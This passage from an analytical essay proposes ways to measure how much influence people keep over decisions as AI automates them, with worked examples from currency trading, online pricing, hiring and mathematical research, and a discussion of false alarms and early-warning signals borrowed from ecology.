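| Labour share of income | Usually late | Indirectly | Fairly | Yes, but slowly |
| Effect of each human intervention | As influence falls | Yes, if combined with the number of interventions | Yes, in a randomised test | Needs an experiment |
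| Unique human information reaching outcomes | Probably | Yes | Fairly | Difficult |
| Time left to intervene | Often | Only sets an upper limit | Partly | Yes, from logs |
| Ability to resume work without AI | Varies | No, but shows whether people could recover it | Only if the test is a surprise | Expensive |

The human share of activity is the easiest indicator to measure but also the easiest to misread, because it excludes orders that people delegate to automated agents. Researchers can still use it to decide where to look.

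Labour's share of income is a better measure of human influence over a whole economy than over a single decision. Suppose a retailer has $100 million left after paying its suppliers and spends $60 million of that on wages, a labour share of 60 percent. If it replaces pricing managers who cost $2 million with software that costs almost nothing, the share falls to 58 percent, which an ordinary swing in profits could hide. If it instead replaces $20 million worth of warehouse workers with robots, the share falls to 40 percent, even though the same people still set the prices. The size of the fall is therefore a poor guide to how much influence people have lost over prices. The labour share does track how much the retailer needs its workers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence as that need declines.

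The effect of each human intervention is the indicator that most closely matches the counterfactual definition of influence. This effect can rise as people withdraw, as price impact does in Kyle's model, so it has to be multiplied by how often people intervene.

Unique human information is information that people have and the software lacks. Suppose a program's forecasts explain 60 percent of the variation in a shop's sales, and adding the manager's forecasts raises this to 66 percent. The manager's unique contribution is then 6 percentage points. Testing whether this information affects prices requires changing what the manager knows and checking whether the price changes. This indicator could give an early warning because a company has a commercial reason to listen to people only while they improve its results. If the manager's contribution falls to zero, the company no longer has that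 reason to keep a manager, even though the manager may still be setting prices.

The time left to intervene is

margin = time until the action is hard to undo − time a person needs to notice, understand and stop it

If a program waits two hours before putting 5,000 new prices into effect, one reviewer has about 1.4 seconds to check each price. A company could increase that time by lengthening the wait without assigning anyone to check the prices, so the calculation should include the number of reviewers on duty.

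Whether an organisation can resume work without AI affects whether a loss of human influence would be permanent. Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. The obvious test is to switch the software off for a day, but if managers know the date, they will schedule their best people and the result will overstate how well the organisation can work without AI.

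### Does finance show what will happen elsewhere?

Finance automated early and kept good records, so it is tempting to treat it as a preview. Written out, the argument is:

1. In currency trading, the orders people typed lost nearly all their influence on the exchange rate within ten years.
2. When those orders lost influence, people lost influence.
3. This happened because software was faster and cheaper, and competition punished firms that kept using people.
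4. Software will become better or cheaper than people in most other sectors too.
5. Nothing about those sectors will protect people's influence.

Therefore, people will lose influence in most sectors.

The EBS results support the claim about typed orders, at least for bank dealers' market orders. The second premise is much weaker, because savers and fund managers can influence prices without typing an order. The third premise is plausible, though no experiment has isolated competition as the cause. Recent progress in AI makes the fourth far easier to believe than it was in 2017, when the EBS data ended. The remaining question is whether other sectors differ in ways that matter.

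| | Currency trading | Online retail pricing | Hiring | Mathematical research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the result of a decision is clear | Seconds to months | Days to months | A year or more, and rarely for rejected applicants | Minutes for a machine-checked proof, years for whether a question was worth asking |
| Advantage of speed | Milliseconds | Hours | Days | Credit for being first |
| Who can withdraw support | Savers and clients | Shoppers and shareholders | Employers, and applicants with other offers | Funders, universities and readers |
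| Main legal limits | Trading rules and automatic halts | Consumer and competition law | Discrimination and data protection law | Few |

The data available for improving a program may matter most. A trading program gets a score within seconds, which makes it easy to improve. With a hiring program, the employer has to wait a year to learn whether a recruit was any good, and never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. Proof-checking software scores mathematical proofs very quickly and reliably, so in this respect research is more like trading than hiring is.

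Trades happened too fast for a person to approve each one. Slower sectors avoid this problem, since an employer can spend three days choosing an accountant and lose little, but people can still lose influence in other ways. The hotel managers had days to respond to each recommendation and still seem to have lost influence.

Savers own the money that fund managers invest and can usually withdraw it. An applicant owns no part of the system that judges the application, and a mathematician who rents time on a company's model can't stop the company from changing it. Ownership therefore gives many people more control over finance than over these other sectors, so using finance as a guide would lead us to overestimate human influence in them.

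Law could instead help keep people involved. The European Union gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, such as hiring decisions. This rule guarantees a person a role, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* warns that formal authority could persist after effective influence has gone. Rivals may also want each other to keep people in charge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects military leaders to replace human operators with faster AI, but suggests that each nation might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep human control of their weapons.

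The argument from finance therefore works best where results come back quickly, acting quickly is an advantage and there are few legal constraints. Online pricing meets these conditions fairly well, but hiring meets them rather poorly.

### Online retail pricing

At Zalando, blocking managers' overrides raised the affected prices by 14 percent, so each override had cut the price by about 12 percent. Here is that result with an invented one for a few years later:

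| | Prices overridden | Average cut per override | Effect on the average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando's experiment | 7% | 12% | −0.84% |
| Invented later year | 2% | 18% | −0.36% |

Each override now has 50% more effect, perhaps because managers save them for the clearest cases, but the managers' total effect has fallen by more than half. A company that reported only the middle column would appear to be giving its managers more influence. The last column works because Zalando's managers could only lower prices. If they could also raise them, the company should average the size of the changes, regardless of direction.

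A retailer could measure its managers' unique information by asking them to write down what they know that the software doesn't, such as that a footballer will wear a particular jacket on Saturday. It would then give the software a random half of these notes. If products whose notes the software received earned no more over a whole season than products whose notes it didn't, either the managers had little to add or the software failed to use it. Testing a second program on the same notes could help show which explanation is right.

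Shoppers also influence prices by refusing to pay them, and a program that updates its estimates every hour may respond to shoppers faster than a manager would. Automating a retailer's pricing could therefore give its managers less influence and its customers more.

### Hiring

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for each vacancy and software forwards 20 of them to a recruiter. The recruiter makes every later choice, so people look firmly in charge when their influence is measured by the share of decisions they make.

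A better test is to restore some of the rejected applications, much like adding discarded bids to a committee's shortlist. For each of 40 vacancies, the employer adds five randomly chosen rejected applications, 200 in total, without telling the recruiter which they are. If recruiters want to interview 30 percent of them, the software has removed about 144 people a recruiter would have wanted to interview for a typical vacancy. If recruiters want to interview 1 percent, they mostly agree with the software's rejections, and the screening has saved them time without much effect on whom they interview.

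With 200 restored applications, an estimate of 30 percent is accurate to within about 6 percentage points. The test measures agreement with recruiters, who have prejudices too, so it doesn't show whether their judgments are right. To find that out, the employer would have to hire some of the restored applicants and wait a year.

Simple indicators are especially unreliable in hiring because of legal incentives. If the law is stricter about decisions that software makes alone, employers have a reason to get a person to click "reject" on each application. A log of the time spent on each rejection would reveal the worst cases. An employer could also hold rejections for three days before sending them so that recruiters could intervene, but this would only help if they had enough working hours to review the applications. Reading 500 applications for three minutes each takes 25 hours. A firm that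 has halved its recruiting staff may therefore be unable to return to reading every application, even if the remaining recruiters are as skilled as before.

### Mathematical research

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect every point in a network. If cables between three towns would cost $1 million, $2 million and $3 million, the first two connect all the towns for $3 million. For large networks, computer scientists wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. Since 1995 they have had one that achieves this on average by making random choices, but for decades they could not find one that always achieves it without randomness.

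One indicator appeared on 23 November 2026, when Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to check, simplify and clarify the work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported their statement in his November 2026 post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

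This paper would count as 100 percent human if measured by its authors, but close to zero if measured by the source of its main ideas. Neither number measures influence, which depends on the outcome in question and on who or what would have replaced the person. People can influence which problems get solved, how soon, and whether anyone understands the solution, but not whether a theorem is true. If these three authors hadn't asked, somebody else with the same model might well have asked soon afterwards, because the problem was famous after decades of people thinking it important. The three authors' individual influence on the timing could therefore be small, even though researchers as a group had a large influence on the choice of problem.

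The trend is fast, and it matters more than any one paper. In an earlier post, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson noted that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

To measure unique human information, researchers could run a model on 200 open math problems, giving it an expert's notes on a random half and only the problem statement on the rest. If it solved 30 of the problems with notes and 29 of those without, the notes would add little to finding proofs. Experts might still add something to choosing problems. To test that, other mathematicians could rate questions proposed by people and by models, without knowing which were which. Researchers would have to repeat these tests with each new model.

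The work still left to a paper's authors could also be automated. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, comes with files for the proof-checking language Lean, so a computer can check its results. Its acknowledgement credits two versions of Astra with help on the writing and on "some proofs", and the help with proofs could range from a routine lemma to the central idea. Journals could make such acknowledgements a usable indicator by asking who proposed the problem, who had the main idea and who checked the proof, though authors would have some incentive to slant their answers.

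The shortest-path paper cites the spanning-tree paper from the same month. In research, the margin for intervention is the gap between the time others take to build on a result and the time people need to understand it. Machine checking makes it safe to build on a proof nobody has understood, but if that becomes normal, people will have less influence over the direction of the subject.

Mathematicians' ability to resume work without AI depends on whether they keep learning. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. In the model, people who make an effort to learn for themselves also add to the shared knowledge. According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI discourages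 so much learning that they end up worse off. Mathematics departments could watch for a decline in learning by giving students an unfamiliar problem to solve without AI each year and comparing the results with earlier years.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose 10 of 100 sectors are losing human influence. An indicator catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
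|---|---|---|---|
| Losing influence | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not losing influence | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 26 alarms are true, or 31 percent, even though the indicator classifies 80 of the 100 sectors correctly. False alarms outnumber true ones because they can occur in nine times as many sectors. The share of true alarms would rise if people were losing influence in more sectors, even if the indicator stayed the same. With 40 such sectors, it would give 32 true alarms and 12 false ones, so 73 percent of its alarms would be true.

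False alarms accumulate with repeated use. If the indicator runs once a year and its errors are independent from year to year, about two thirds of the unaffected sectors will have had at least one false alarm after five years, and many people would by then be ignoring its warnings.

If researchers apply a second test with the same error rates to the 26 flagged sectors, it confirms on average 6.4 of the true alarms and 3.6 of the false ones. This raises the proportion of true alarms to 64 percent, but 3.6 of the 10 real cases go undetected, compared with 2 after the first test alone.

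This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two measures of AI use would probably both wrongly flag a sector where people use a lot of AI but remain firmly in control, so the second would add almost nothing. It makes more sense to screen sectors with a cheap measure, such as the human share of activity or the time left to intervene, and then run an experiment in the flagged sectors. An experiment that blocks some overrides or restores some rejected applications costs far less than a mistaken ban on automation.

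How many false alarms to accept depends on how bad a miss would be. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people can respond to problems as they emerge. If so, a missed case would only delay their response. But if the loss of influence could be permanent, getting 8 real warnings is well worth running 18 unnecessary experiments.

Nobody knows the indicators' error rates, because there are so few confirmed cases. Even if an indicator had caught eight out of ten, its real catch rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. A warning that led a profession to win back its influence would also look like a false alarm in the data, because, as Jedlička points out, a prediction can defeat itself by provoking people to prevent what it describes.

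### Borrowing warning signs from ecology

Some lakes and grasslands change slowly for years and then collapse. Ecologists have found that a system close to such a tipping point may recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. A simple version is

deviation next week = a × deviation this week + new disturbance

where the deviation is the distance from the usual level. If a is 0.5, only 3 percent of a disturbance is left after five weeks. If a is 0.9, 59 percent is left. With disturbances of the same size, the variance is also about four times as large, because it is proportional to 1/(1 − a²). A rise in a, or in the variance, could therefore give a warning before the usual level itself has changed much.

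This kind of warning helps only if a sector has a tipping point. Acemoglu and colleagues' model has one, because if the shared stock of knowledge falls below a critical level, too few people learn enough to rebuild it. By contrast, the manual share of price discovery on EBS shrank over a decade, and a simple graph of that share would have given enough warning.

The system also has to approach the tipping point slowly compared with how fast it recovers. A new AI model can change what software is able to do in a day, without recovery slowing beforehand. When a is near 0.5, an estimate from 30 yearly observations has a standard error of about 0.16, so even a rise to 0.7 would be hard to detect. Larger disturbances would also raise the variance without any change in a, and each new model release is a large disturbance. Jedlička notes that major social disruptions are notoriously hard to foresee,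 often even for the people taking part in them, and this probably applies to statistical forecasts too.

Recovery times are more useful when measured directly. When pricing or screening software fails, the company can record how long its staff take to resume normal work without it. If that took two hours in January and two days in December for a similar failure, people are losing the ability to take over, whether or not there is a tipping point ahead.
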